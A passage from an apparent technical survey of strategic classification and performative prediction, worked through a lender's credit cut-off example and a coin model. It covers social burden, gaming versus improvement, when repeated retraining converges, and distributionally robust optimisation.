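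The Jury also has to know the costs. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) considers a learner who knows neither people's costs nor their original features and has to learn from their responses to one classifier after another. The paper compares the learner's losses with those the best fixed classifier would have had, given how people would have responded to that classifier.

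### Raising the cut-off, and who pays

The lender can undo the whole effect by raising its cut-off to 70. Applicants who started between 60 and 70 now move up to 70, and nobody who started below 60 finds the effort worthwhile. The lender accepts the same 40% of applicants as before anyone responded, 80% of them repay, and its risk is 0.30 again.

| Original score | Cut-off of 60 | Cut-off of 70 |
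|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | Refused | Refused |
| 50 to 60 | Accepted, after 5 points of effort on average | Refused |
| 60 to 70 | Accepted at no cost | Accepted, after 5 points of effort on average |
| Above 70 | Accepted at no cost | Accepted at no cost |

The burden falls on applicants between 60 and 70, whom the lender always wanted. They have to spend effort to distinguish themselves from applicants who started in the 50s and moved up, and they gain only the loan they would have received anyway if nobody had responded to the model.

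Jagadeesan and colleagues measure this harm by social burden, the average effort that people with a good outcome would have to make to be accepted. For the lender's repayers, it rises from 7.2 points at a cut-off of 60 to 11.4 points at 70. This average includes repayers with low scores, who will never make the effort. Braverman and Garg, in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), instead count only the effort that qualified people actually make. Their average per repayer rises much less, from 0.53 to 0.63 points. But it leaves out the harm to repayers who give up, so it would be zero at a cut-off so high that nobody tried to reach it.

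The burden is also uneven when some people can respond more easily than others. Suppose that a random half of the applicants can't change their scores. The lender then does best with a cut-off of 65. It accepts applicants from the other half who started at 55 or more, but refuses those who are stuck between 60 and 65, though it would gain by lending to them. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, reviews a 2019 result by Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan in which the best classifier likewise made mistakes in favour of the group that could adapt more easily and against the other group. Hu and colleagues also found that subsidising adaptation can leave everyone worse off.

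### Gaming and improvement

So far, applicants have raised their scores without becoming more likely to repay. But someone who raises a score by paying off old debts may also become a safer borrower, and a lender has no reason to discourage that.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes improvement from gaming by cause and effect. A response is an improvement if it causes a better outcome, and gaming if it changes the prediction but not the outcome. Telling them apart therefore requires knowing what would have happened to the same person with different features. The school that counts books would need to know whether a child would do better if the parents bought more books, not just whether children in homes with more books do better.

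The lender can use its old records to answer only the second kind of question. In those records, people who score 60 repay five percentage points more often than people who score 55. Moving from 55 to 60 may raise a person's chance of repayment by the full five points if the score measures something that affects repayment, such as the size of their debts, but it may change nothing if the score only reflects something else, such as a steady income. The old records are equally consistent with both explanations.

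New records may not be enough to show whether applicants gamed the score or improved. Suppose 1,000 people apply after the response, so that about 100 of them score exactly 60. If they all gamed the score, about 55 of those 100 will repay, and if they all improved, about 60 will. The sampling error in that number is about 5, so the lender could not confidently tell the two cases apart even after the loans have come due.

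Podimata credits Miller, Milli and Hardt with first showing formally that designing rules that encourage improvement and discourage gaming amounts to finding the causal model. Later methods address this difficulty by adding assumptions or experiments. Some assume that the modeller already knows which features are causal, meaning that changing them changes the outcome, and which are only proxies. Others vary the decision rule and observe the results. If the lender gave more weight to debt in some randomly chosen branches and repayment then improved there, that would be evidence that reducing debt improves repayment. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) notes that earlier methods that learn from published rules in this way were limited to regression, where the model predicts a number instead of making a yes-or-no decision.

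A rule that encourages improvement may not be the most accurate one. Podimata describes work by Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod that treats better outcomes, accurate predictions and correct causal estimates as three separate goals. The number of books might predict a child's results very well, but a school would improve those results more by rewarding study.

### People who respond imperfectly

Jagadeesan and colleagues argue that perfect best response describes people's behaviour poorly. It predicts a spike of people at the threshold and an empty region just below it, such as the lender's missing applicants between 50 and 60. They point to American credit scores from 2003, when lenders commonly used a cut-off of 620 for their best rates. The scores showed neither a jump at 620 nor a gap below it. This evidence is only suggestive, because lenders also looked at other information and did not all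 use the same cut-off.

Simple repairs do not solve the problem. If people's costs differ, some stay where they are, but everyone who moves still moves exactly to the threshold. If people choose only an approximately best response, the spike at the threshold spreads upwards, but still nobody moves and stops just short of it.

The spike also makes the distribution map jump when distance is measured by total variation. If the lender raises its cut-off from 60 to 60.1, a tenth of the population leaves the score of 60 and nearly all of it reappears at 60.1. The total variation distance between the two populations is therefore about 0.1, and it stays near 0.1 however small the rise. The earth mover's distance is only 0.19 points even when the cut-off rises from 60 to 61, and the map's sensitivity in that distance is 0.2. Jagadeesan and colleagues also prove that if a random share of the population,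 however small, does not respond, repeated retraining never settles on a threshold.

They propose a noisy response model, in which each person makes the best response to a slightly wrong idea of the threshold. The error is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and it represents anything that makes people respond imperfectly, including poor information and limited control over their own features. Adding the noise to people's final features instead would also remove the spike, but some people would then spend more than acceptance is worth to them.

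Suppose the lender's applicants misjudge the cut-off of 60 with σ = 5 points. A tenth of them still raise their scores. Of these, half aim too low and the lender refuses them, and a fifth were already above 60, so only 3% of all applicants gain acceptance by responding. The lender accepts 43% of applicants, of whom 78% repay. The map is now smooth as well. Raising the cut-off by a tenth of a point changes the population by at most 0.01 in total variation distance.

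The best policy depends heavily on which behavioural model is used, as the next table shows. Social burden is in points per repayer.

| How applicants respond | Best cut-off | Risk at 60 | Risk at 70 | Risk at the best cut-off | Social burden at the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | 60 | 0.300 | 0.313 | 0.300 | 7.2 |
| Everyone responds, with noise | 63 | 0.303 | 0.308 | 0.302 | 8.4 |
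| Half respond perfectly, half not at all | 65 | 0.306 | 0.306 | 0.303 | 9.2 |
| Everyone responds perfectly | 70 | 0.313 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 11.4 |

If applicants respond with noise, a lender that assumes perfect responses and sets its cut-off at 70 does worse than one that ignores responses and keeps its cut-off at 60. It also imposes a higher burden on applicants.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a general version of this pattern for a single score. They consider all models of behaviour in which nobody puts in more effort than acceptance is worth and lowering the threshold never causes anyone to lose acceptance. Among these, perfect best response gives the highest optimal threshold and therefore the highest social burden. In the lender's case, nobody who starts below 60 can reach 70 without putting in more than 10 points of effort. Raising the cut-off above 70 could therefore exclude only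 people the lender wants, whichever of these models is right.

The limit on spending also reduces how much the lender has to learn. If the lender knows that its best cut-off is between 60 and 70, only applicants who start between 50 and 70 can gain acceptance by raising their scores, so it needs to study only their behaviour. To estimate σ, Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest asking a sample of people what they believe the rule is, which avoids testing bad rules on the public. But their guarantee for this approach is weak: if σ is 5 and the lender estimates 4.9, the bound still allows an error rate 20 percentage points above the lowest achievable.

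Other models consider what people know about the decision rule. Podimata describes work by Bechavod and colleagues in which people learn about a rule from their peers, so some groups know more about it than others. Ghalme and colleagues compare published rules with hidden ones and find that hiding a rule can raise or lower the number of errors. Publishing a rule makes it easier to game but also makes people's responses easier to predict.

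People may also copy others. In a model by Mofakhami and colleagues, which Kehrenberg and colleagues describe, people whom the lender refuses take on features from randomly chosen members of the population. If the lender's refused applicants copied scores like this, each score below 60 would become 0.6 times as common as before, and each score above 60 would become 1.6 times as common. The lender would then accept 64% of applicants, but only 61% of those accepted would repay if copying did not change anyone's chance of repayment. Copying would only reweight the existing scores, whereas best responders create a spike at 60.

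## When the population responds, does retraining find a good model?

The usual remedy for a changed population is to retrain on newer data. But if the population changed because of the model, retraining changes it again, and a lender could keep retraining for years as its applicants keep responding. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if people respond weakly enough and the loss function is well behaved. The resulting model is the best one for the population it produces, but a different model may still have a lower loss on the population that it would produce.

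### The stable point and the optimum

The performative risk of a model is its risk on the population that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E(ℓ(Z; θ)), with Z drawn from D(θ).

The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable point is a model θ that has the lowest risk of all models on the population D(θ), so retraining on that population returns θ.

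A stable model only has to do better than other models on the population it produces. The optimum has to do better on its own population than each other model would do on the population that model would produce. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this makes an optimum much harder to certify. A lender can check stability using data from a single deployment, but to confirm an optimum it would have to know how people would respond to every model it hasn't tried.

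Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the outcome Y is 1 with probability

1/2 + μX + εθX,

and 0 otherwise. The model predicts this probability as 1/2 + θX, and its loss is the squared error. The number μ measures how strongly X is related to the outcome to begin with, and ε measures how far the outcome follows the prediction.

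Let μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. If nobody acts on predictions, 70% of cases with X = 1 have outcome 1, so ordinary training gives θ = 0.2. Deploying that model raises the share to 72%, so retraining gives θ = 0.22. Deploying the new model raises it to 72.2%, and the next round gives θ = 0.222. Each round replaces θ with μ + εθ, and the only value this update leaves unchanged is μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.222.

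The performative risk works out as 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25.

| Model | θ | Prediction when X = 1 | Actual frequency when X = 1 | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.200 | 70% | 72% | 0.2020 |
| Stable point | 0.222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| Optimum | 0.250 | 75% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

The stable model predicts the frequency exactly, while the optimum exaggerates it. Exaggerating lowers performative risk because it pushes outcomes further from 50%, which makes them easier to predict. So a model can lower its risk by making people more predictable, which whoever deploys it may not want. Retraining also moves the model away from the optimum. A user who deployed θ = 0.25 and then retrained in the usual way would get 0.225, and further retraining would bring the model back to the stable point.

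### When retraining converges

Let G(θ) be the model that retraining produces after the deployment of θ. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem has three conditions:

- The distribution map has sensitivity ε in earth mover's distance.
- The loss is smooth. Its gradient with respect to the parameters changes by at most β per unit of change in the data or in the parameters.
- The loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least γ in every direction of the parameters.

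Under these conditions,

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) × ‖θ − θ′‖.

If ε is below γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is less than 1. Then there is exactly one stable point, and retraining converges to it from any starting model. With a factor of a half, seven rounds reduce the model's distance from the stable point to less than 1% of its original size. In the coin example β and γ are both 2, so the factor is 0.1, and the distance does shrink to a tenth of its size each round.

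The update contracts when βε < γ, meaning that retraining brings any two models θ and θ′ closer together. Retraining on the population that θ′ produces gives G(θ′), where the average gradient over that population is zero. The population that θ produces is at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ away, and each unit of distance changes the average gradient by at most β, so the average gradient at G(θ′) over θ's population is at most βε‖θ − θ′‖. Strong convexity makes the gradient grow by at least γ for each unit of distance from the minimum, so G(θ′) lies within (βε/γ)‖θ − θ′‖ of G(θ), the minimum for θ's population. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining therefore converges to the same model from any starting point.

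The lender doesn't have to retrain fully in each round. Taking one gradient step per round on the latest population also converges, though the proof requires the population to respond more weakly to the model than the proof for full retraining does. Even with very small steps, it requires ε to be below γ/(β + γ). Perdomo and colleagues leave open whether gradient steps need this stricter condition or whether their analysis is stricter than necessary.

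A lender also sees only a sample of the population. The theorem has a version for samples, but the number of cases it requires in each round grows like 1/(εδ)^m, where δ is the accuracy wanted and m is the number of variables. With ten features and an outcome, halving δ takes about 2,000 times as much data. The requirement is so large because the proof needs the sample to be close to the population in earth mover's distance, which is usually far harder than fitting a few parameters well.

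### Retraining that goes round in circles

Perdomo and colleagues show with small examples that retraining can fail when any one of these conditions does.

Suppose that a model predicts a number θ between 0 and 1 under squared loss, and that the outcome is 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Something like this happens when a navigation system recommends the fastest road and so many drivers take it that another road becomes faster, an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. No stable point exists, because the outcome always differs from the prediction that led to it. The optimum is 1/2, with a loss of 1/4, while 0 and 1 each have a loss of 1.

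The population jumps in that example, but retraining can also fail when the population responds only slightly to the model. Suppose the loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ. If θ is positive, so is y, and retraining picks θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the next round picks θ = 1. Retraining keeps alternating between −1 and 1 however small ε is, although 0 is a stable point. This happens because the loss is linear in θ, so a tiny change in the population can move its minimum from one end of the range to the other. Strong convexity mainly speeds up training in ordinary learning, but here convergence can depend on it. Retraining can alternate in the same way when the loss is strongly convex but has a kink, which makes it non-smooth.

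Retraining can also fail to settle if the population responds too strongly. With squared loss and an outcome of 1 + εθ, retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. If ε is 0.5, θ settles at 2. If ε is 2, a model that starts at 0 goes to 1, 3, 7 and 15, moving further from the stable point at −1 each time.

Another problem with the lender's case is that the theorem doesn't apply to it. The map's sensitivity is only 0.2 when all applicants make their best response, but a hard cut-off has a loss that jumps. With the cut-off at 60, applicants who started between 50 and 60 all end up at exactly 60, and 55% of them repay. The lender needs 60% to break even on its losses, so if it records scores to a tenth of a point, retraining raises the cut-off to 60.1. The applicants move up to the new cut-off, and the process repeats for about 50 rounds. It stops at 65, where the people who have moved up repay 60% of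 the time on average. The lender's risk is then 0.303, compared with the lowest possible risk of 0.300 at a cut-off of 70. That cut-off is also stable, so retraining would keep a lender there if it started there.

If a random half of the applicants can't change their scores, retraining never settles on a cut-off. The cut-off again rises gradually from 60, but at about 64 the lender is refusing so many good applicants stuck just below it that retraining on its data moves the cut-off back to 60, and the rise starts again. Jagadeesan and colleagues' result about people who do not respond, mentioned earlier, covers this case.

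### How far the stable point can be from the optimum

When retraining does converge, the result may be close to the optimum. Let L be the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for a strongly convex loss, every stable point and every optimum satisfy

‖θ_optimum − θ_stable‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ.

Let d be the distance between the stable model and the optimum. Strong convexity implies that, on the stable model's population, the optimum's risk exceeds the stable model's by at least γd²/2. The optimum's risk on its own population is no higher than the stable model's performative risk, which is the stable model's risk on its own population. The optimum's risk must therefore differ by at least γd²/2 between the two populations. These populations are at most εd apart, so the difference is at most Lεd. Hence γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, and dividing by d gives the bound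 d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

For the coin, if θ stays between 0 and 0.5 so that every prediction is a valid probability, L is 1 and the bound is 0.1. The actual distance is 0.028.

The bound is much less helpful when people respond more strongly, even if retraining converges. Let μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.6, again with θ between 0 and 0.5. The convergence theorem applies because ε is less than γ/β, which is 1. Retraining settles at θ = 0.25, with a performative risk of 0.1875, but θ = 0.5 has a performative risk of only 0.10. The bound on the distance is 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 between the two ends of the range of models.

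In this case the performative risk is 0.25 − 0.2θ − 0.2θ². It is concave (it curves downwards), although the squared error curves upwards for every fixed population. The reason is that θ affects the risk twice, once through the predictions and once through the population. If the lender tests a model φ on the population that θ produced, the risk is

1/4 − 2φ(μ + εθ) + φ².

For a fixed θ, this is an upward parabola in φ, so each round of retraining is an easy problem. When φ = θ, the middle term becomes −2εθ², which outweighs the +θ² if ε is above a half. In the coin example, retraining therefore converges when the response strength ε is between a half and 1, even though the performative risk is concave. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that their convergence conditions don't rule out a concave performative risk.

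Retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk. If ε is 0.6 again but μ is zero, X has no relation to the outcome until somebody makes a prediction. With θ allowed to range from −0.5 to 0.5, retraining converges to θ = 0, which predicts 50% for everybody. That prediction exactly matches the outcome's probability in the population it produces, but its performative risk is 0.25, the highest of any model in the range. With θ = 0.5, the model would predict the outcome with certainty when X = 1, and the outcome would occur 80% of the time, giving a lower risk of 0.20.

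### A simulated credit market

Perdomo and colleagues also ran retraining on a simulated population of borrowers. They used real records of 18,357 people, chosen so that 45% had defaulted, from a credit dataset on Kaggle, a data-science competition website. The records had ten features, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Borrowers could change three of them: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real-estate loans they had.

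A bank predicts default using logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients, which makes the loss strongly convex. Each borrower changes three features from x to x′ to minimise θ·x′ + ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε). The first term is the predicted risk score, and the second discourages large changes, less strongly when ε is larger. The best response is to subtract εθ from the features, so everyone moves by the same amount in the same direction. These changes don't affect anyone's actual chance of default.

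The experiment tested ε at 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. Only ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition (γ/β was below 0.03), so the condition seems stricter than necessary. The largest value seems unrealistic for borrowers, because even a coefficient of 0.01 would then move everybody by ten standard deviations. In a run with ε = 80, accuracy stayed close to 70% throughout, so the response caused little loss of accuracy that retraining could have recovered.

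A smaller version had only two features, both of which borrowers could change, so that Perdomo and colleagues could plot the whole performative risk. Retraining ended near the optimum when ε was small and oscillated when it was large.

The simulated borrowers follow a smooth response rule by design, so the experiment tests the theory but is not evidence about real borrowers. In Perdomo and colleagues' version, the borrowers also return to their original features before each response, though the simulator, part of a software package called WhyNot, has a setting that lets changes persist.

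### Neural networks

Strong convexity in the parameters excludes neural networks, whose loss has many separate valleys. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, get round this by working with predictions instead of parameters. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction, whatever kind of model produced it. They assume that the population depends only on the model's predictions, and that the χ² divergence between the populations of two models is at most ε times the average squared difference between their predictions. If the set of possible prediction functions is convex, retraining then converges whenever

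√(Cε) × M/γ < 1.

Here γ is the curvature of the loss as a function of the prediction, M is the loss's steepest slope, and C limits how much rarer any kind of case can become after a deployment.

This theorem can't cover a spike of applicants at the lender's cut-off, because the spike makes the χ² divergence infinite. But Mofakhami and colleagues show that they could not simply have kept the earth mover's distance, because retraining can then alternate for ever even when the response is weak. For actual networks, retraining is only certain to reach a neighbourhood of the stable point. A network generally can't produce the average of the predictions of two others of the same size, so the set of possible predictions isn't convex. The neighbourhood is smaller if the networks can approximate the right predictions more closely. This guarantee also assumes that each round finds the best network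 for its data, which gradient descent may not do.

They tested the theory on the same credit data, with the copying response from the previous section limited to features that people can change. The bank refuses each applicant with a probability equal to the predicted risk plus a constant δ. For networks, the theory guarantees convergence when δ is above 0.67, and a small network did converge at 0.7 and 0.9. But at δ = 0.7 every applicant has at least a 70% chance of refusal, so most of the copying would happen whatever the network predicted. The guarantee thus covers a population that responds only a little to differences between models.

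Mofakhami and colleagues suggest that the stable network relies less on the features that people can change. Copying pairs the same person's outcome with different values of those features in each round, so the features become less useful for prediction.

### Populations with a memory

All of these results assume a fixed distribution map. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj prove that retraining still converges when the population also depends on its own past, if the model and the past both have a weak enough influence on the population.

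Memory mainly slows convergence. Suppose that in each round the coin's bias moves only halfway to the value it would eventually reach under the current model. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, retraining then gives 0.2, 0.21, 0.2155 and 0.2185, instead of 0.2, 0.22 and 0.222. The stable point is the same, because the bias stops moving only once it has reached that eventual value, but the gap to it shrinks by 45% in each round instead of 90%. A lender that stops retraining once two successive models look alike could therefore stop while its applicants are still adapting.

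### If nobody retrains the model

Some users can't retrain because they have no outcome data from after deployment or because training costs too much. In *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023) study how much worse a fixed model can become. They allow people's responses to change outcomes as well as features. In their example, an applicant with $40,000 of debt and $20,000 of savings uses the savings to pay down the debt, because the model penalises debt twice as heavily as it rewards savings.

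For a model h trained on a source population S, they show that

error on D(h) ≤ error on S + λ + ½d.

The term λ is the lowest total error any single model could have on the two populations. The term ½d is the largest difference between the populations in how often two models disagree. The formula has the same form as an older bound for shifts that don't depend on the model.

The bound is loose for the lender. Counting both kinds of mistake equally, a cut-off of 60 misclassifies 26% of applicants before anyone responds. The best single cut-off misclassifies 25% of applicants in each population, so λ is 50%. Cut-offs of 50 and 60 give different decisions for 10% of the original applicants and for almost none after the response, so ½d is 10%. The bound on the new error is therefore 86%, while the actual error is 25%. Most of the slack comes from λ, which is large whenever outcomes are hard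 to predict, even if people hardly respond. The bound would be much tighter in a task where one model could be almost perfect on both populations.

Chen and colleagues bound how far a model's error can exceed the lowest error any model achieves on its own population, and derive separate versions of this bound for covariate shift and label shift. They also prove lower bounds on the error a model must have on at least one of the two populations.

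### Looking for the optimum itself

Retraining doesn't search for the optimum, because each round treats the current population as fixed. A lender that wants the optimum has to learn how the population changes with the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that if the lender understands this response well enough to simulate it, it can try as many models as it likes without deploying any. Otherwise it has to learn from real deployments.

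Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic proposed doing this in two stages. The user first deploys a few different models to estimate the response, then chooses the model with the lowest performative risk under that estimate. For the coin, two models are enough, because the response is a straight line with two unknowns. When X = 1, the outcome is 1 in 70% of cases with θ = 0 and in 75% with θ = 0.5. The difference implies ε = 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and the 70% figure implies μ = 0.2. The user can then calculate the optimum, 0.25, without having deployed it.

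Sampling error matters less than the form of the population's response. With data on 10,000 people for each model, the standard error of the estimated optimum is about 0.005, well below the distance of 0.028 between the optimum and the stable point. But if the response isn't a straight line, collecting more data from the same two models won't reveal that.

Even when the estimate is right, the second stage can be hard, because gradient methods are guaranteed to find the optimum only when the performative risk is convex. In the coin example, the risk is convex only if ε is below a half, whereas retraining converges for any ε below 1.

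### Exploring without a formula for the response

A lender that doesn't want to assume a form for the population's response can treat the choice of model as a bandit problem, in which a player chooses repeatedly between options with unknown rewards and has to balance trying new options against using the best one so far. Here every possible model is an option. With an ordinary bandit method, the lender would learn only the risk of each model it tried. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner observe that the lender learns much more, because it sees the whole population that the model produced.

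The lender can use that population to calculate the risk of any other model θ′. The result differs from θ′'s performative risk because deploying θ′ would have produced a different population. But the two populations are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart, so the error is at most Lε‖θ − θ′‖. A single deployment therefore gives upper and lower limits on every model's performative risk, and the lender can discard any model whose lower limit is above another model's upper limit.

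Suppose the user of the coin model knows only that ε is at most 0.1 and L at most 1, and deploys θ = 0.2 to a very large number of people. The performative risk there is 0.202. On the same population, θ′ = 0.4 has a risk of 0.234. This differs from the performative risk of θ′ by at most 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so that performative risk is at least 0.214, and the user can rule out θ′ without deploying it. The same calculation rules out every θ below 0.14 or above 0.34. An ordinary bandit method given only the value 0.202 could not have ruled out any model.

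We learn more from one deployment when the population responds more weakly to the model. If ε were zero, the limits would coincide and the first population would be enough to find the optimum.

### Adjusting a pretrained network

Both approaches take a lot of resources for large networks, because they need training data from many deployments. *Adjusting Pretrained Backbones for Performativity* (Demirel, Kong and colleagues, 2024) keeps an existing network fixed and trains only a small adapter to predict the change a deployment will cause. It considers only label shift. The population may depend on its own past as well as on the deployed model.

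The user first has to name a statistic that determines the shift, such as the model's accuracy on each class. The adapter learns to predict the next class shares from this statistic. It then multiplies the network's probability for each class by

predicted share of the class / its share in the original training data,

and picks the class with the highest result. Suppose that the network was trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs and gives a picture a 60% chance of showing a cat. If the adapter expects 70% of the next pictures to show dogs, the score for a cat is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the score for a dog is 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56, so the answer changes to dog. This is the correction for label shift that the lender used on the broker's applicants, except that the adapter predicts the new shares before the deployment and the lender estimated them afterwards.

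Demirel and colleagues simulated populations that shift towards a model's weaknesses, as in benchmarks whose designers collect examples that earlier models got wrong. On image and language tasks, the adapter learned the response from a few rounds of ordinary retraining, and accuracy after deployment fell much less than with standard fine-tuning methods. The adapter also worked when they replaced the underlying network. It could predict which of several candidate models would lose the most accuracy once deployed, so a user can choose between them before deploying one.

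That is a step towards the optimum, though the method doesn't search all models for the lowest performative risk. It also depends on the user specifying the right statistic, and Demirel and colleagues tested it on shifts they had generated themselves.

### How many deployments each approach needs

Deployments are often the scarcest resource. A lender may have to wait a year or more to see who defaults, and a bad trial model harms real applicants. The table compares the approaches, where δ is the desired accuracy.

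| Approach | What it finds | Deployments | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated retraining | Stable point | Grows like log(1/δ) | Weak response, well-behaved loss |
| Estimate the response, then optimise | Optimum | d + 1 for a linear response to d parameters | Form of the response |
| Bandit exploration | Optimum | Up to order 1/δ^d | Upper limit on the sensitivity |
| Adapter on a pretrained network | Model suited to the next population | A few rounds of retraining | Label shift, known statistic |

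The rates for retraining and exploration come from a comparison by Mofakhami and colleagues, in which d measures the problem's dimension. If d is 3, reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the number of rounds for retraining and multiplies that for exploration by up to 1,000. The count for a linear response ignores sampling error, and can be lower if the response has a simpler structure, as in the credit simulation, where a single unknown number determines how everyone responds.

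Whether the optimum is worth the extra deployments depends on how strongly people respond. In the first coin example, the two trial models, θ = 0 and θ = 0.5, each have a performative risk of 0.25, which is 0.049 more than the stable point's. Moving from the stable point to the optimum lowers the risk by only 0.0006, so it would take about 80 rounds at the optimum to make up for each trial round. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.6, the same two models have risks of 0.25 and 0.10. Their average of 0.175 is below the stable point's 0.1875, so the experiment lowers the average risk even while it is running.

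## Can worst-case protection allow for a responding population?

To find the performative optimum, a lender has to estimate how applicants respond to the model, and the estimate may be wrong. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) protects against wrong assumptions about a population. In ordinary DRO, however, the lender fixes the uncertainty set before choosing the model, and here the population depends on which model the lender chooses. Newer methods let the set change with the model. They work well when people's responses hurt the model's user, but they can do worse than using a rough estimate when the responses help.

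### Why a fixed uncertainty set isn't enough

*Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) gives a pricing example in which retraining fails. Ordinary DRO also fails on it. Suppose a shop sells 100 − 2θ units at a price of θ, so it sells 60 units at a price of 20. If the shop treats that demand as fixed, it expects a revenue of 60θ and raises the price without limit. Guarding against any demand between 40 and 80 doesn't help, because the worst-case revenue is 40θ, which also grows without limit as the price rises. If the range includes zero demand, the worst-case revenue is zero at every price, so the method can't choose between prices. The actual revenue is θ(100 − 2θ), which peaks at 1,250 when the price is 25.

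The shop can repair the set in two ways. It can put a separate uncertainty set around the population D(θ) that each model produces, or it can start from a set of possible distribution maps, such as every demand line whose slope is between 1.5 and 3. A map affects the performative risk of θ only through the population it assigns to θ, so a set of maps also gives one set of populations for each model. The two approaches differ in how the uncertainty varies between models. With an unknown slope, the shop is sure of its demand at a price of zero and less sure as the price rises, whereas a ball of the same radius around every D(θ) makes it equally unsure at every price.

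If the shop guards against slopes from 1.5 to 3, the worst case is always 3, and the best price is 16.7, which guarantees revenue of at least 833. A shop that trusts its best guess of 2 charges 25 and earns 1,250 if the guess is right, but only 625 if the slope is 3. When the slope is 2, the cautious price earns 1,111, only 139 less than a price of 25.

### The robust performative optimum

Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, start from an assumed map D, which may be wrong. Their uncertainty set contains every map D̃ for which

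KL(D̃(θ)‖D(θ)) ≤ ρ for every model θ.

The robust performative risk of θ is the highest average loss that any of these maps gives it, and the robust performative optimum is the model with the lowest such risk. As in ordinary DRO with a KL ball, a minimum over one number replaces the maximum over populations:

robust risk of θ = min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λρ + λ log E_D(θ)(exp(ℓ/λ)) ].

This formula differs from the ordinary one only in that the average is over D(θ), which changes with θ. For a fixed λ, the user minimises the average of exp(ℓ/λ) over D(θ). This is a performative risk with a steeper loss, so any method that can find an ordinary performative optimum can find this one. Xue and Sun alternate between this step and a one-dimensional search for λ. A user without a particular radius in mind can choose λ directly and skip the search.

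In one of their examples, the loss is θz, and z has a normal distribution with mean a₁θ + a₀ and standard deviation σ. The robust risk adds √(2ρ) × σ|θ| to the assumed risk, which penalises large parameters. If a₀, a₁ and σ are 1 and ρ is 0.02, the ordinary optimum is θ = −0.5 and the robust one is θ = −0.4. Choosing the robust optimum raises the risk from −0.25 to −0.24 if the assumed map is right, but lowers it from −0.15 to −0.16 in the worst case.

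If the set contains the true map, no model's true performative risk can exceed its robust risk. This also limits how much worse the robust optimum can be than the true optimum, θ*. The robust optimum's true risk is at most its own robust risk, which is at most the robust risk of θ*. For small ρ, the robust risk of θ* is about √(2ρV) above its risk under the assumed map, where V is the variance of its loss under that map. The robust optimum's true risk therefore exceeds that of θ* by at most about √(2ρV), plus any amount by which the assumed map overstates the risk of θ*. Xue and Sun's stated bound omits this second part because their proof treats the assumed and true risks of θ* as equal.

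Xue and Sun's bound for a user who trusts the assumed map is √2 × B × √K, where the loss lies between 0 and B, and K is the largest KL divergence between the true and assumed populations over all models. An error in the map at a model nobody would deploy can therefore loosen this bound, whereas the robust guarantee requires the map to be roughly right only at the robust optimum and at θ*. Xue and Sun acknowledge that they are comparing two upper bounds, either of which may be loose.

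The KL ball also restricts which mistakes the method can cover. Suppose the lender assumes that everyone between 50 and 60 raises their score to a cut-off of 60. The assumed population then has nobody in that range, and neither does any population in the KL ball around it. Those populations can have more or fewer people at 60, but they leave out the simplest error, that some applicants don't respond. Xue and Sun suggest a version based on earth mover's distance as future work.

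### Tests with the wrong map

Xue and Sun tested the method on the simulated credit market from the previous section. The bank assumes that the strength of the borrowers' response, ε, is 0.5, but the true value may be anywhere from 0 to 1. As the radius ρ increased, the robust model's risk varied less with the true ε. When the range of possible ε was wide, the robust model's worst risk was lower than the ordinary optimum's, but too large a radius made the robust model worse. With ρ = 0.04, the robust model had a lower balanced error rate (the average of the error rates for the two classes) than the ordinary optimum at every true ε, even at 0.5, where the bank's map was correct. This is possible because both models minimise the logistic loss, not the error rate.

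A second test simulated a bank that had tried too few models. The bank had seen how borrowers responded to changes in two coefficients and assumed that they could not alter the other seven features. The ordinary optimum had the lower risk when this assumption was correct, but the robust model had the lower worst-case risk when the other features responded by a moderate or large amount in either direction.

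The third test used synthetic data with an 80% majority group and a 20% minority, for which no single linear rule worked well. The response was known, but the model had no group labels. Increasing the robustness narrowed the gap in risk between the groups but raised the overall risk. To choose how much robustness to use, Xue and Sun needed group labels for only 125 people, compared with 12,500 unlabelled training cases. They aimed to keep the minority's risk within 25% of the majority's, and the chosen setting came reasonably close.

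Choosing ρ is harder without such data. One option is to list the maps that seem plausible and raise ρ until the ball around the robust model's population covers them all. A radius of −log(0.2), or 1.6, is always enough for an unlabelled group that makes up at least a fifth of the population. But this radius is about 40 times the one that worked well in the credit test, and Xue and Sun warn that such a choice can be too conservative.

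### A coin that follows the prediction

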